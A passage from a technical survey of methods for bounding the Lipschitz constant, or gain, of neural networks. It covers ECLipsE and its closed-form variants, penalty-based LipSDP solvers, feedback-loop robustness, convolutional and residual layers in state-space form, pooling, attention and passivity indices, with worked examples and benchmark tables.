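ECLipsE-Fast avoids SDPs altogether. It uses a single number $\lambda$ for the whole layer and ignores $W_{k+1}$. With $\sigma = \lambda_{\max}(F_k)$, the smallest eigenvalue of $X_k = 2\lambda I - \lambda^2 F_k$ is $2\lambda - \lambda^2\sigma$. This is largest at

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\sigma} ,$$

where it equals $1/\sigma$. Making the smallest eigenvalue of $X_k$ large keeps $X_k^{-1}$ small, which tends to keep $F_{k+1}$ small.

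For the small network $\mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x-1)$, $F_1 = W_1W_1^\top$ has all four entries equal to 1, so $\sigma = 2$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. Then

$$X_1 = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac34 & -\tfrac14 \\ -\tfrac14 & \tfrac34 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X_1^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac32 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac32 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 X_1^{-1} W_2^\top = \tfrac32 - 1 + \tfrac32 = 2 ,$$

and the gain bound is $\sqrt2 \approx 1.414$. It lies between the true constant 1, which LipSDP certifies, and the product bound 2.

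The formula chooses $\lambda$ for the wrong direction here. The smallest eigenvalue of $X_1$ has eigenvector $(1,1)$, which $W_2 = (1,-1)$ maps to zero. Along $(1,-1)$ the eigenvalue is $2\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ would be better, and the bound approaches 1 as $\lambda$ approaches 1. For $\mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(x-1)$, $W_2 = (1,1)$ and the best choice is $\lambda = 1/2$, which gives the exact constant, 2. Both networks have the same first layer, so no rule that ignores $W_2$ can be optimal for both.

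ECLipsE-Fast is never worse than the product bound. Since $X_k \succeq I/\sigma$, the next eigenvalue satisfies $\lambda_{\max}(F_{k+1}) \le \sigma\|W_{k+1}\|^2$, and chaining these inequalities gives the product of the squared norms. (The published proof has $=$ in place of $\succeq$, which, taken literally, would make the two bounds equal.) On the network with two hidden layers, ECLipsE-Fast gives 1.80, and the product bound is 3.24.

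The cost is of order $nm^3$. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* extends the same recursion to bounds that hold only in a region of input space.

### Better closed-form multipliers

Syed and Hu noticed that the recursion accepts many other formulas. A positive diagonal $\Lambda_k$ keeps $X_k$ positive definite exactly when

$$\Lambda_k^{-1} \succ \tfrac12 F_k ,$$

so any diagonal matrix that dominates $\tfrac12 F_k$ will do. They propose four. Below, $\lambda_i$ is the multiplier of neuron $i$, and $c$ is a constant to tune.

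| Name | Multiplier | Range of $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| ECLipsE-SN | $\lambda_i = c/\lambda_{\max}(F_k)$ | $0 < c < 2$ |
| ECLipsE-GC | $\lambda_i = c/\sum_j \lvert F_{k,ij}\rvert$ | $0 < c < 2$ |
| ECLipsE-GCS | $\lambda_i = c\,q_i/\sum_j q_j\lvert F_{k,ij}\rvert$ | $0 < c < 2$ |
| ECLipsE-Shift | $\lambda_i = 1/\big(T_{ii} + c\,\lVert\tfrac12F_k - T\rVert\big)$ | $c > 1$ |

ECLipsE-SN with $c = 1$ is ECLipsE-Fast. ECLipsE-GC uses Gershgorin's circle theorem, which implies that a symmetric matrix is positive definite if each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. ECLipsE-GCS adds positive weights $q_i$, which Syed and Hu suggest setting to the diagonal entries of $F_k$. ECLipsE-Shift first subtracts a diagonal matrix $T$, usually half the diagonal of $F_k$, and then uses the spectral norm to bound only the remainder.

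Except for ECLipsE-SN, these formulas give each neuron its own multiplier. This matters when neurons work on different scales, as in the earlier network that computes $\mathrm{relu}(10x_1)/10$ and $\mathrm{relu}(x_2)$, where $F_1 = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$. ECLipsE-Fast sets both multipliers to $0.01$ and gets a bound of 7.09, while ECLipsE-GC with $c = 1$ sets them to $0.01$ and 1 and gets the exact constant, 1.

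The best formula and the best $c$ vary from network to network. On four three-layer digit classifiers, ECLipsE-Shift with $c = 1.7$ gave the smallest bounds, between 3% and 8% below those of ECLipsE-Fast, while ECLipsE-GC gave larger bounds than ECLipsE-Fast on three of the four. On deep random networks, ECLipsE-GC gave the smallest bounds, and raising $c$ from 1 to 1.3 in ECLipsE-SN made its bound larger. Syed and Hu therefore recommend trying several values of $c$ in every formula and keeping the smallest result, which is valid because each result is a proven bound. Each run takes about as long as ECLipsE-Fast.

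### Replacing the solver

*On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) keeps all the multipliers free and turns LipSDP into a problem that gradient methods can solve. These methods need far less memory than interior-point methods and run in standard deep-learning software.

The idea is to drop the matrix constraint and charge a penalty for violating it. Write the constraint as $C \preceq 0$, where $C$ depends linearly on the unknowns, and let $\zeta$ be the objective, scaled so that its optimum is twice the gain bound. The new problem is to minimise

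$$\zeta + \rho\,\max\big(0, \lambda_{\max}(C)\big) ,$$

where only the signs of the unknowns are still restricted. If $\rho$ is large enough, the minimum is exactly the same as before. The difficulty is knowing how large it has to be.

Wang and colleagues find a value from the increments themselves. Violating the constraint by $\varepsilon$ can lower $\zeta$ by at most $\varepsilon$ times the trace of the matrix in the dual problem, which represents the products of the entries of $(1, \Delta x, \Delta h_1)$. That trace corresponds to $1 + \|\Delta x\|^2 + \|\Delta h_1\|^2$. One may assume $\|\Delta x\| \le 1$, and since relu never enlarges a difference, the increment of neuron $i$ is at most the length of row $i$ of $W_1$. For one hidden layer and a scalar output it is therefore enough to take

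$$\rho = 2 + \sum_i \|\text{row } i \text{ of } W_1\|^2 .$$

They add the inequalities on the individual neurons as redundant constraints, which make this limit part of the problem without changing the optimum. They call the resulting problem EP-LipSDP and their implementation LipDiff.

The penalised objective is never below its minimum, so every iterate gives a valid gain bound and the user can stop at any time. Wang and colleagues provide a starting point that gives the product bound. To save time, they estimate $\lambda_{\max}(C)$ with the Lanczos algorithm, whose estimates never exceed the true value, so a rigorous bound needs an accurate eigenvalue at the final iterate.

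They applied LipDiff to classifiers for the image datasets CIFAR10 and ImageNet, which they note are too large for standard solvers or chordal methods. But when Xu and Sivaranjani ran LipDiff on five random 50-layer networks, its bounds ranged from about 5 times to 2.6 million times the product bound. A run from the recommended starting point should never end above the product bound, so their runs must have started elsewhere or had numerical problems. For deeper layers, the penalty $\rho$ also contains products of squared spectral norms, and a very large penalty makes gradient methods slow and unstable.

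### Bounds and running times

Xu and Sivaranjani used a laptop with a 12-core processor and 16 GB of memory. Times from different papers are not directly comparable.

| Network | Method | Gain bound | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20 layers of 80 | Product bound | 4.02 | – | Xu and Sivaranjani |
| Random, 20 layers of 80 | LipSDP-Neuron | 3.08 | 303 s | Xu and Sivaranjani |
| Random, 20 layers of 80 | ECLipsE | 3.08 | 28 s | Xu and Sivaranjani |
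| Random, 20 layers of 80 | ECLipsE-Fast | 3.54 | 0.05 s | Xu and Sivaranjani |
| Random, 100 layers of 100 | Product bound | 95.3 | – | Xu and Sivaranjani |
| Random, 100 layers of 100 | ECLipsE | 57.7 | 189 s | Xu and Sivaranjani |
| Random, 100 layers of 100 | ECLipsE-Fast | 74.6 | 0.19 s | Xu and Sivaranjani |
| Random, 100 layers of 100 | ECLipsE-GC | 67.6 | less than ECLipsE-Fast | Syed and Hu |
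| Digits, 3 layers of 100 | ECLipsE-Fast | 18.79 | – | Syed and Hu |
| Digits, 3 layers of 100 | ECLipsE-Shift | 17.32 | similar to ECLipsE-Fast | Syed and Hu |
| Digits, 203,530 parameters | LipSDP | 4.82 | 47 s | Wang and colleagues |
| Digits, 203,530 parameters | LipDiff | 4.98 | 9.8 s | Wang and colleagues |

Syed and Hu generated their random networks with Xu and Sivaranjani's code, and the two papers' ECLipsE-Fast values agree after rounding, so the networks are evidently the same. At 100 layers, then, ECLipsE-GC closes about 40% of the gap between ECLipsE-Fast and ECLipsE without solving any SDP.

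These algorithms handle depth better than width. On random networks with 50 layers of 200 neurons, ECLipsE took 23 minutes, about as long as LipSDP applied to the network in pieces, and its bound was only slightly better (77% of the product bound instead of 79%). With 300 neurons per layer, it did not finish within half an hour. ECLipsE-Fast handled 1,000 neurons per layer in 16 seconds, but its bound was 91% of the product bound, so on wide random networks it improves little on multiplying the layers' spectral norms.

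### Networks in feedback with a physical system

A network that controls a machine affects its own future inputs, so a gain bound for the network alone does not determine how the whole loop responds to disturbances. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) use the layerwise recursions to bound the sensitivity of such a loop. The loop consists of a linear physical system (the plant), the network, and an uncertain component, such as an actuator of imprecisely known strength. An incremental integral quadratic constraint describes the uncertain component.

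Let $d_t$ be the disturbance at time $t$, $e_t$ the signal whose sensitivity matters, and $z_t$ the state of the plant. The loop has incremental gain at most $\gamma$ if, for every pair of disturbances and every time $T$,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \|\Delta e_t\|^2 \;\le\; \gamma^2 \sum_{t=0}^{T} \|\Delta d_t\|^2 + \chi(z_0, z_0') ,$$

where $\chi$ is a nonnegative function that vanishes when the two starting states are equal. The proof uses a quadratic storage function of the state increment, and its LMI contains the LipSDP matrix as one part. The same LMI shows that without a disturbance, any two trajectories approach each other. They need not settle at a fixed point, however. In a counterexample from the paper, an uncertain gain switches between 0.1 and 0.2 at every step. With a constant offset of 1, every trajectory ends up alternating between about 2.76 and 2.93.

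The full LMI has at least one row per neuron. The small-gain method, a common shortcut, replaces the network with its gain bound. This makes the LMI small but discards all information about which directions the network amplifies and how those directions align with the plant.

Wang and colleagues' decomposition keeps more of that information. Let $\xi$ collect the plant signals that the network's input depends on, and let $w$ be the network's output. The plant and the network interact only through these signals, so one can place a quadratic function between them:

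$$q(\Delta\xi, \Delta w) = \Delta\xi^\top Y_1 \Delta\xi + 2\,\Delta\xi^\top Y_3\,\Delta w + \Delta w^\top Y_2\,\Delta w .$$

One LMI, for the network, proves that $q \le 0$, so $-q$ is a supply rate for the whole network. A second LMI, for the plant, uses $q \le 0$ to prove the gain bound. Splitting the problem this way adds no conservatism, because $q$ can be the plant's own quadratic form plus a small margin. The small-gain method is the special case $Y_1 = -I$, $Y_3 = 0$ and $Y_2 = I/L^2$, where $L$ here denotes any gain bound for the network.

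The network's LMI still grows with depth, so the algorithm uses a recursion to shrink it. Starting from $X_0 = -Y_1$ instead of the identity, ECLipsE or one of its relatives fixes the multipliers of every layer except the last. This leaves an LMI whose size depends only on the plant and the widths of the last two layers. Fixing multipliers early loses some accuracy, so the algorithm iterates. In each round, it computes the early multipliers for the current $Y_1$, optimises $Y_2$, $Y_3$ and the last multiplier, and then updates $Y_1$. It runs for at most ten rounds. If it finds no certificate for a given $\gamma$, a larger search might still find one.

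Wang and colleagues tested two artificial plants with networks of 50 neurons per layer, and a model of one spacecraft docking with another. In the docking model, a network with two hidden layers of 256 tanh neurons adds a correction to a standard linear controller, and each thruster's strength may be off by 5%. The gain measures how strongly a disturbance in thrust affects relative position and velocity.

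| Plant | Network | Full LMI | Small gain | Alternating method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 20 layers | 6.48 | 7.40 | 6.51 |
| One state | 100 layers | out of memory | 7.35 | 6.49 |
| One state | 5,000 layers | out of memory | 7.61 | 6.92 |
| Five states | 20 layers | 7.76 | 9.82 | 7.91 |
| Five states | 100 layers | out of memory | 9.72 | 7.98 |
| Five states | 5,000 layers | out of memory | 10.29 | 7.72 |
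| Docking | 2 hidden layers | 1.15 | 1.79 | 1.23 |

The last two columns show the best result from any scalable multiplier method. EP-LipSDP gave the best result in every row except those with 5,000 layers. In those rows, EP-LipSDP ran out of memory, ECLipsE took more than an hour, and ECLipsE-GC gave the smallest bounds. EP-LipSDP's results, computed with LipDiff, were good up to 100 layers, which suggests that the poor results Xu and Sivaranjani got with it came from their set-up. The alternating method took about as long as the small-gain method for a single value of $\gamma$, but these times don't include the search for the smallest $\gamma$ that works.

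In the docking model, the alternating method closes almost 90% of the gap between the small-gain method and the full LMI. The full LMI for this network fits in a laptop's memory, so the example tests the reduction's accuracy on a realistic plant. The evidence that the reduction scales comes from the artificial plants.

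## Convolutional, pooling and residual layers

The methods so far treat every layer as a full weight matrix. Networks for images and audio mostly use convolutional layers, which slide one small set of weights, called the kernel, along a signal and compute a weighted sum at each position. A signal can have several channels, which are separate values at each position, such as the red, green and blue values of a pixel.

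A convolution is a linear map, so one can write it out as an ordinary weight matrix and run LipSDP on it. For a kernel with two weights $K_0$ and $K_1$, one channel and a signal of length 4, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} K_0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ K_1 & K_0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & K_1 & K_0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & K_1 & K_0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

This is a Toeplitz matrix, meaning that each diagonal repeats a single value. At length 1,000 it has a million entries, but only 1,999 are nonzero, and those take only two values. Image layers have even larger matrices. For example, a layer with 3-by-3 kernels and 32 channels in and out has 9,216 weights, but on a 14-by-14 image its matrix has 6,272 rows and columns, or about 39 million entries. A full layer metric would add almost 20 million unknowns, and the resulting bound would hold only for images of that size.

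### A convolution as a system with memory

In their 2022 paper on one-dimensional convolutions, Pauli and colleagues avoid the large matrix by treating position as time. The layer processes the signal one position at a time and keeps the earlier entries it still needs in an internal state. With $x_t$, $v_t$, $y_t$ and $z_t$ for the input, pre-activation, output and state at position $t$,

$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + B x_t, \qquad v_t = C z_t + D x_t + b, \qquad y_t = \phi(v_t) .$$

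The two-weight kernel computes $v_t = K_0 x_t + K_1 x_{t-1} + b$. Its state only has to hold the previous input, $z_t = x_{t-1}$, so $A = 0$, $B = I$, $C = K_1$ and $D = K_0$. A kernel with weights $K_0, \dots, K_r$ needs the last $r$ inputs, and the matrices become

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} K_r & \cdots & K_1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = K_0 .$$

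The matrices $A$ and $B$ only shift old inputs through the memory, while $C$ and $D$ contain all the trained weights. None of the four depends on the length of the signal. Zero padding treats the signal as zero before its first position, so $z_0 = 0$.

Deep-learning software usually centres the kernel, so that $v_t$ also depends on $x_{t+1}$. Renumbering the outputs turns such a kernel into the form above.

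### The dissipativity LMI

For a fully connected layer the storage term was zero. A convolutional layer has a state, so the term comes back. Let the storage be $\Delta z_t^\top P\, \Delta z_t$ for some positive semidefinite matrix $P$, and require that at every position it grows by no more than the supply:

$$\Delta z_{t+1}^\top P\, \Delta z_{t+1} - \Delta z_t^\top P\, \Delta z_t \;\le\; s(\Delta x_t, \Delta y_t) .$$

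As before, the S-procedure brings in the activation constraint $2\Delta y_t^\top \Lambda(\Delta v_t - \Delta y_t) \ge 0$. Substituting the state equations and collecting terms in $\Delta z_t$, $\Delta x_t$ and $\Delta y_t$ gives the LMI

$$\begin{pmatrix}
P - A^\top P A & -A^\top P B & -C^\top \Lambda \\
-B^\top P A & R - B^\top P B & S^\top - D^\top \Lambda \\
-\Lambda C & S - \Lambda D & 2\Lambda + Q
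\end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

Setting $A$, $B$ and $C$ to zero and $D = W$ recovers the LMI for a fully connected layer.

If the LMI holds, the storage inequality holds at every position. Adding it up from $t = 0$ to $N - 1$ cancels all the storage terms except the first and the last:

$$\Delta z_N^\top P\, \Delta z_N - \Delta z_0^\top P\, \Delta z_0 \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} s(\Delta x_t, \Delta y_t) .$$

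With zero padding, both signals start from the same state, so $\Delta z_0 = 0$ and the second term vanishes. The first term is nonnegative, so dropping it keeps the inequality valid. The total supply is therefore nonnegative, as incremental dissipativity requires of a layer with a state. The length $N$ appears only in the summation, not in the LMI, so a single solution of the LMI covers signals of every length.

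For the two-weight kernel with one channel, set $Q = -1$, $S = 0$ and $R = \gamma^2$. The LMI is

$$\begin{pmatrix} P & 0 & -K_1\lambda \\ 0 & \gamma^2 - P & -K_0\lambda \\ -K_1\lambda & -K_0\lambda & 2\lambda - 1 \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 ,$$

and the smallest feasible $\gamma$ is $|K_0| + |K_1|$, reached at $\lambda = 1$ and $P = |K_1|\gamma$. The storage matrix has a concrete meaning here. Each input entry affects two outputs, the current one and the next, and $P$ is the part of its allowance $\gamma^2$ that the layer carries forward. With $K_0 = 3$ and $K_1 = 1$, the allowance is 16, of which 12 covers the current output and 4 the next:

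$$(3\Delta x_t + \Delta x_{t-1})^2 \le 12(\Delta x_t)^2 + 4(\Delta x_{t-1})^2 .$$

A bound that holds for every length must be at least as large as the layer's Lipschitz constant at each length. For relu and $K_0 = K_1 = 1$, that constant at length $N$ is $2\cos(\pi/(2N+1))$, which is 1 at length 1, about 1.62 at length 2 and 1.98 at length 10. The LMI gives 2, the smallest bound that holds for all lengths.

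As before, setting $R = X_{k-1}$, $Q = -X_k$ and $S = 0$ joins the layers. Each layer metric now has one row per channel and is the same at every position. At the end, most classifiers flatten all positions into one vector for the fully connected layers. The first fully connected layer's input metric then contains one copy of the last convolutional metric per position. Because the flattened vector has a fixed length, only the convolutional part of the network has a bound for inputs of any size.

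### Images

An image extends in two directions, so its state has two parts. Gramlich, Pauli and colleagues (2023), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as 2-D systems*, describe convolutions on images with a model that Roesser proposed in 1975:

$$\begin{pmatrix} z_1[i+1, j] \\ z_2[i, j+1] \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} A_{11} & A_{12} \\ A_{21} & A_{22} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} z_1[i,j] \\ z_2[i,j] \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} B_1 \\ B_2 \end{pmatrix} x[i,j] .$$

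The state $z_1$ moves down the rows, and $z_2$ moves across the columns. In the construction from *State space representations of the Roesser type for convolutional layers* (2024), $z_2$ holds recent inputs from the same row, while $z_1$ holds partial sums from the rows above. For the layer with 3-by-3 kernels and 32 channels, $z_1$ and $z_2$ have 128 entries in total. Its LMI has 192 rows, whatever the size of the image.

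The LMI has the same form as in one dimension, except that $P$ must be block-diagonal, with blocks $P_1$ for $z_1$ and $P_2$ for $z_2$. At each pixel, the storage leaving downwards and to the right is at most the storage arriving from above and from the left, plus the supply. Summing over the image cancels every transfer between neighbouring pixels. Zero padding makes the storage entering at the top and left edges zero, and the storage leaving at the bottom and right edges is nonnegative.

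Take the kernel

$$v[i,j] = x[i,j] + x[i,j-1] + x[i-1,j] - x[i-1,j-1] .$$

Here $z_2[i,j] = x[i,j-1]$ and $z_1[i,j] = x[i-1,j] - x[i-1,j-1]$, so $v = x + z_1 + z_2$. With $P_1 = 2$, $P_2 = 4$ and $\gamma^2 = 8$, the slack in the storage inequality is a perfect square:

$$2\Delta z_1^2 + 4\Delta z_2^2 + 8\Delta x^2 - 2(\Delta x - \Delta z_2)^2 - 4\Delta x^2 - \Delta v^2 = (\Delta z_1 - \Delta z_2 - \Delta x)^2 .$$

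This proves a gain of $\sqrt8 \approx 2.83$, which the layer approaches on large images. Adding up the absolute weights would give 4.

For a convolution without activation functions, Pauli and colleagues note that the condition is exact for one-dimensional signals but only sufficient in two or more dimensions. In those cases, a true gain bound may have no proof in which the storage splits into one part that moves down and one that moves across. The compact form also loses some freedom in any dimension, because it uses one multiplier per channel, whereas the unrolled matrix allows a separate multiplier at every position and metrics that link different positions.

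A convolutional layer with stride 2 computes an output only at every second position. Stacking each pair of neighbouring inputs into one vector with twice as many channels turns it into a convolution with stride 1. State-space model layers, whose matrices $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ are trained, already have the required form. A later section covers LipKernel, which trains convolution kernels that satisfy the LMI by construction.

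### Pooling

Pooling layers shrink a signal by replacing each window of $\ell$ positions with a single value per channel, either the average or the maximum. Suppose first that the windows do not overlap, so that the stride equals the window size. For average pooling, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$(\Delta y)^2 = \frac{1}{\ell^2}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \Delta x_t\Big)^2 \le \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} (\Delta x_t)^2 ,$$

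so the Lipschitz constant is $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, or $1/2$ for 2-by-2 windows. A change that is the same at every position in the window attains it. For max pooling, the maximum moves by no more than the largest change in the window, so the constant is 1. Changing only the largest entry attains it.

The two also differ in which metrics they allow. With several channels, average pooling satisfies

$$\Delta y^\top T\, \Delta y \le \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \Delta x_t^\top T\, \Delta x_t$$

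for every positive semidefinite $T$, because a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. For max pooling, the corresponding inequality (without the factor $1/\ell$) holds for every diagonal $T$ with nonnegative entries but can fail for other matrices.

Max pooling can increase a distance that depends on differences between channels. Suppose that, in a window of two positions, the first channel changes from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 5)$ to $(1, 5)$. Both channels change by the same amounts, so a metric that measures only the difference between channels gives zero for the input change. But the first maximum rises from 0 to 1 while the second stays at 5, so the difference between the outputs changes by 1. This happens because max pooling can select different positions in different channels, whereas average pooling applies the same weights to every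 channel.

Pooling needs no separate LMI. One replaces $X_k$ with $\rho^2 X_k$ in the matrix for the preceding convolution, where $\rho$ is the pooling constant, and keeps $X_k$ diagonal for max pooling. For average pooling, Pauli and colleagues simply multiply the final gain bound by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. This ignores how averaging attenuates signals that vary quickly. For example, applying the kernel $x_t - x_{t-1}$ and then averaging over pairs, with no activation in between, gives $(x_t - x_{t-2})/2$. The gain of this combined operation is at most 1, but multiplying the separate gains gives a bound of $2/\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$.

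Overlapping windows increase the constant for max pooling because one entry can be the maximum of several windows. With 3-by-3 windows and stride 2, up to four windows share an entry, and the constant is 2.

### Residual layers

The residual layers that Pauli and colleagues analyse have a small inner network with two weight matrices, and the second activation comes after the addition of the input:

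$$w = \phi(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad y = \phi(W_2 w + x + b_2) .$$

The usual way to bound such a connection is to add Lipschitz constants: if the inner network has gain $L$, adding the input gives at most $1 + L$. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) uses this rule, for instance. It assumes that the two paths always reinforce each other. The LMI keeps track of whether they do:

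$$\begin{pmatrix}
X_{k-1} & -W_1^\top \Lambda_1 & -\Lambda_2 \\
-\Lambda_1 W_1 & 2\Lambda_1 & -W_2^\top \Lambda_2 \\
-\Lambda_2 & -\Lambda_2 W_2 & 2\Lambda_2 - X_k
\end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

The skip connection links $x$ directly to $y$ and makes the two corner blocks nonzero, so the residual layer has to be treated as a whole, with a metric at its input and at its output. Without the skip connection, the matrix would split into one piece per weight matrix, as in LipSDP.

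The function $f(x) = x - \mathrm{relu}(x)$ shows what this can gain. It equals $x$ for negative inputs and 0 otherwise, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, while adding constants gives 2. With $w = \mathrm{relu}(x)$ and a multiplier of 1,

$$(\Delta x)^2 - (\Delta x - \Delta w)^2 - 2\Delta w(\Delta x - \Delta w) = (\Delta w)^2 \ge 0 ,$$

which proves the exact constant. Ten such layers in a row still have gain 1, but the usual rule gives $2^{10} = 1024$.

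### Bounds and running times

In their 2022 experiments, Pauli and colleagues used a network of three one-dimensional convolutions with random kernels of length three and channel sizes 1, 3, 5 and 10. On short inputs, both variants of LipSDP gave smaller bounds than the state-space method. For input lengths above 15, the state-space method gave smaller bounds than LipSDP-Layer, probably because it has one multiplier per channel rather than one for the entire layer. LipSDP's running time rose steeply with input length, whereas the amount of computation needed to analyse a convolution in state-space form does not depend on input length.

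GLipSDP (2024) uses a separate LMI for each layer and handles images. Pauli and colleagues first ran it on the convolutional parts of digit classifiers with 2 to 16 layers, 8 to 32 channels and 14-by-14 inputs. LipSDP on the unrolled matrices ran out of memory on all but the smallest network, where it gave a tighter bound than GLipSDP but took over 5,000 times as long. Gramlich and co-authors' method, which puts all layers into one large LMI, gave the same bounds as GLipSDP, but its speed disadvantage grew with depth.

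They then computed bounds for complete classifiers for MNIST digits and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The table gives the results from the November 2024 revision, with times in seconds in brackets. "Split" means they cut the network into parts and multiplied the parts' bounds. LipLT is a method that requires less computation and needs only spectral norms.

| Network | Lower bound | GLipSDP | GLipSDP, split | LipSDP, split | LipLT | Product bound |
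|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 3.61 | 12.25 (99) | 15.62 (85) | 15.09 (10) | – | 15.86 |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional + 2 full | 3.39 | 6.73 (360) | 8.22 (232) | 7.69 (7,526) | 7.14 | 10.89 |
| MNIST, 4 convolutional + 3 full | 5.08 | – | 22.24 (14,573) | 53.74 (293) | 26.02 | 55.24 |
| MNIST, residual, full | 13.32 | 13.64 (229) | 24.37 (4) | 24.89 | 18.62 | 25.97 |
| MNIST, residual, convolutional | 15.32 | 101.4 (89) | 176.3 (37) | – | 132.0 | 343.1 |
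| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | – | 82.21 (108) | 107.7 (114) | 99.84 (19) | – | 109.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 convolutional + 2 full | 31.09 | – | 1,273 (26,857) | – | 786.9 | 2,057 |

The fully connected residual network has by far the tightest upper bound, only 2.4% above the lower bound. The convolutional residual network also has eight residual layers, but its upper bound is 6.6 times the lower bound. The lower bound may be too low, but the two-dimensional storage and the max pooling at the start of the network both loosen the upper bound.

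Scale is still a problem. GLipSDP ran out of memory on the two largest networks. Splitting made both feasible, but the largest then took about seven and a half hours, and LipLT gave a much smaller bound for that network.

The paper's first version, from May 2024, used networks with much larger bounds, and on one of them the compact form gave a looser bound than the unrolled form. For this convolutional residual network, GLipSDP gave a bound of $3.6 \times 10^8$ in 98 seconds, while split LipSDP on the unrolled matrices gave $9.8 \times 10^7$ in 21.5 hours. Pauli and colleagues attribute the difference to the two-dimensional system description.

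### Attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, combine residual connections with attention layers. An attention layer outputs, for each token, a weighted average over all tokens, with weights given by a softmax of products between tokens. Because of these products, sensitivity grows with the size of the input. For three one-dimensional tokens $0$, $a$ and $-a$, with every weight matrix equal to 1, the derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is $(2a^2 + 1)/3$. No finite gain bound holds for all $a$, so a constraint that implies one must be restricted to a bounded set of inputs.

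Recent bounds for attention keep this restriction and use norms. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* proves that, in the paper's norm, attention has a gain of at most $\max(1, \|v\|\max(\|q\|, \|k\|))$, where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values the layer computes from its tokens. This bound is 1 when these inputs have unit norm. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on any closed and bounded set of inputs with a fixed number of tokens. Neither derivation uses incremental quadratic constraints, and it is unclear whether anyone has extended these constraints to attention.

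## Sector bounds and spectral-norm limits during training

A gain bound computed after training may be too large to be useful, and by then the weights are fixed. In their 2022 letter, Aquino and colleagues limit the sensitivity during training. They require each layer to satisfy an incremental sector condition, then replace that condition with a limit on the layer's spectral norm, which takes little time to compute. Networks trained this way classified more images correctly under attack than ordinary ones. For ReLU networks, however, the norm limits provide no guarantee beyond the product bound.

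### Passivity indices

For a layer with input $x$ and output $y$, the sector condition uses two numbers, the passivity indices $\delta$ and $\nu$:

$$\Delta x^\top \Delta y - \delta\,\|\Delta y\|^2 - \nu\,\|\Delta x\|^2 \ge 0 .$$

This is a supply rate with $Q = -\delta I$, $S = \tfrac12 I$ and $R = -\nu I$. Setting both indices to zero gives incremental passivity. Raising either index makes the condition stricter, and negative values relax it.

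For a scalar function whose chord has slope $t$, dividing by $(\Delta x)^2$ turns the condition into $\delta t^2 - t + \nu \le 0$. If $\delta > 0$, this holds exactly when $t$ lies between the two roots

$$t_\pm = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1 - 4\delta\nu}}{2\delta} ,$$

which are real when $4\delta\nu \le 1$. In the other direction, $t_- + t_+ = 1/\delta$ and $t_- t_+ = \nu/\delta$, so a designer can start from the slopes and work out the indices. With several neurons, $\Delta y$ lies in a ball around $\Delta x/(2\delta)$, and the gain is at most $t_+$.

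| $\delta$ | $\nu$ | Lower slope $t_-$ | Upper slope $t_+$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | $-2$ | $-1$ | 2 |
| 0.4 | $-2$ | $-1.31$ | 3.81 |
| 4 | $-0.4$ | $-0.215$ | 0.465 |
| 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

A sector can provide information that a gain bound lacks. For example, adding a skip connection around a block raises both of its slope bounds by 1. The block $-\mathrm{relu}(x)$ has slopes between $-1$ and 0, so the earlier residual function $x - \mathrm{relu}(x)$ has slopes between 0 and 1, which gives its exact gain of 1.

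Passivity indices can't represent every sector, though. The slopes in that block add up to a negative number, which is impossible with a positive $\delta$. A plain gain bound $\gamma$ is the sector $[-\gamma, \gamma]$, whose slopes add up to zero, so it would need an infinite $\delta$. Aquino and colleagues call the Lipschitz condition a special case of their framework, which is true for general matrices $Q$, $S$ and $R$, but with $S = \tfrac12 I$ one can only approach it.

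The term $\Delta x^\top \Delta y$ causes a more awkward problem, because it is defined only when there are as many outputs as inputs. *Connecting Lyapunov Control Theory to Adversarial Attacks* (Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff, 2019), an early workshop paper, pads the smaller side with zeros. In a digit classifier, this pairs the first ten pixels of the image with the ten class scores. Even when the sizes match, the result depends on the order of the neurons. A two-neuron relu layer with identity weights is passive. If its outputs are swapped, $\Delta x = (1, -1)$ gives $\Delta y = (-1, 1)$ when both neurons are on, so $\Delta x^\top \Delta y = -2$. Yet the rest of the network can undo the swap, so that the network as a whole computes the same function.

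Many layers cannot satisfy the condition with a positive $\nu$. If some nonzero input change leaves the output unchanged, the left side of the condition is $-\nu\|\Delta x\|^2$, which is negative for $\nu > 0$. Such a change exists for every ReLU layer whose neurons can all be off at once, and for every layer with fewer outputs than inputs.

Scalar indices also treat all directions alike. *Matrix-Valued Passivity Indices* (Ru, Peng and colleagues, 2026) replaces $\delta$ and $\nu$ with symmetric matrices for control systems such as power grids. Reducing such a matrix to a single index keeps only its smallest eigenvalue, much as reducing a layer metric to a single gain keeps only the metric's largest eigenvalue. The paper still assumes equal numbers of inputs and outputs.

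### Adding up the layers

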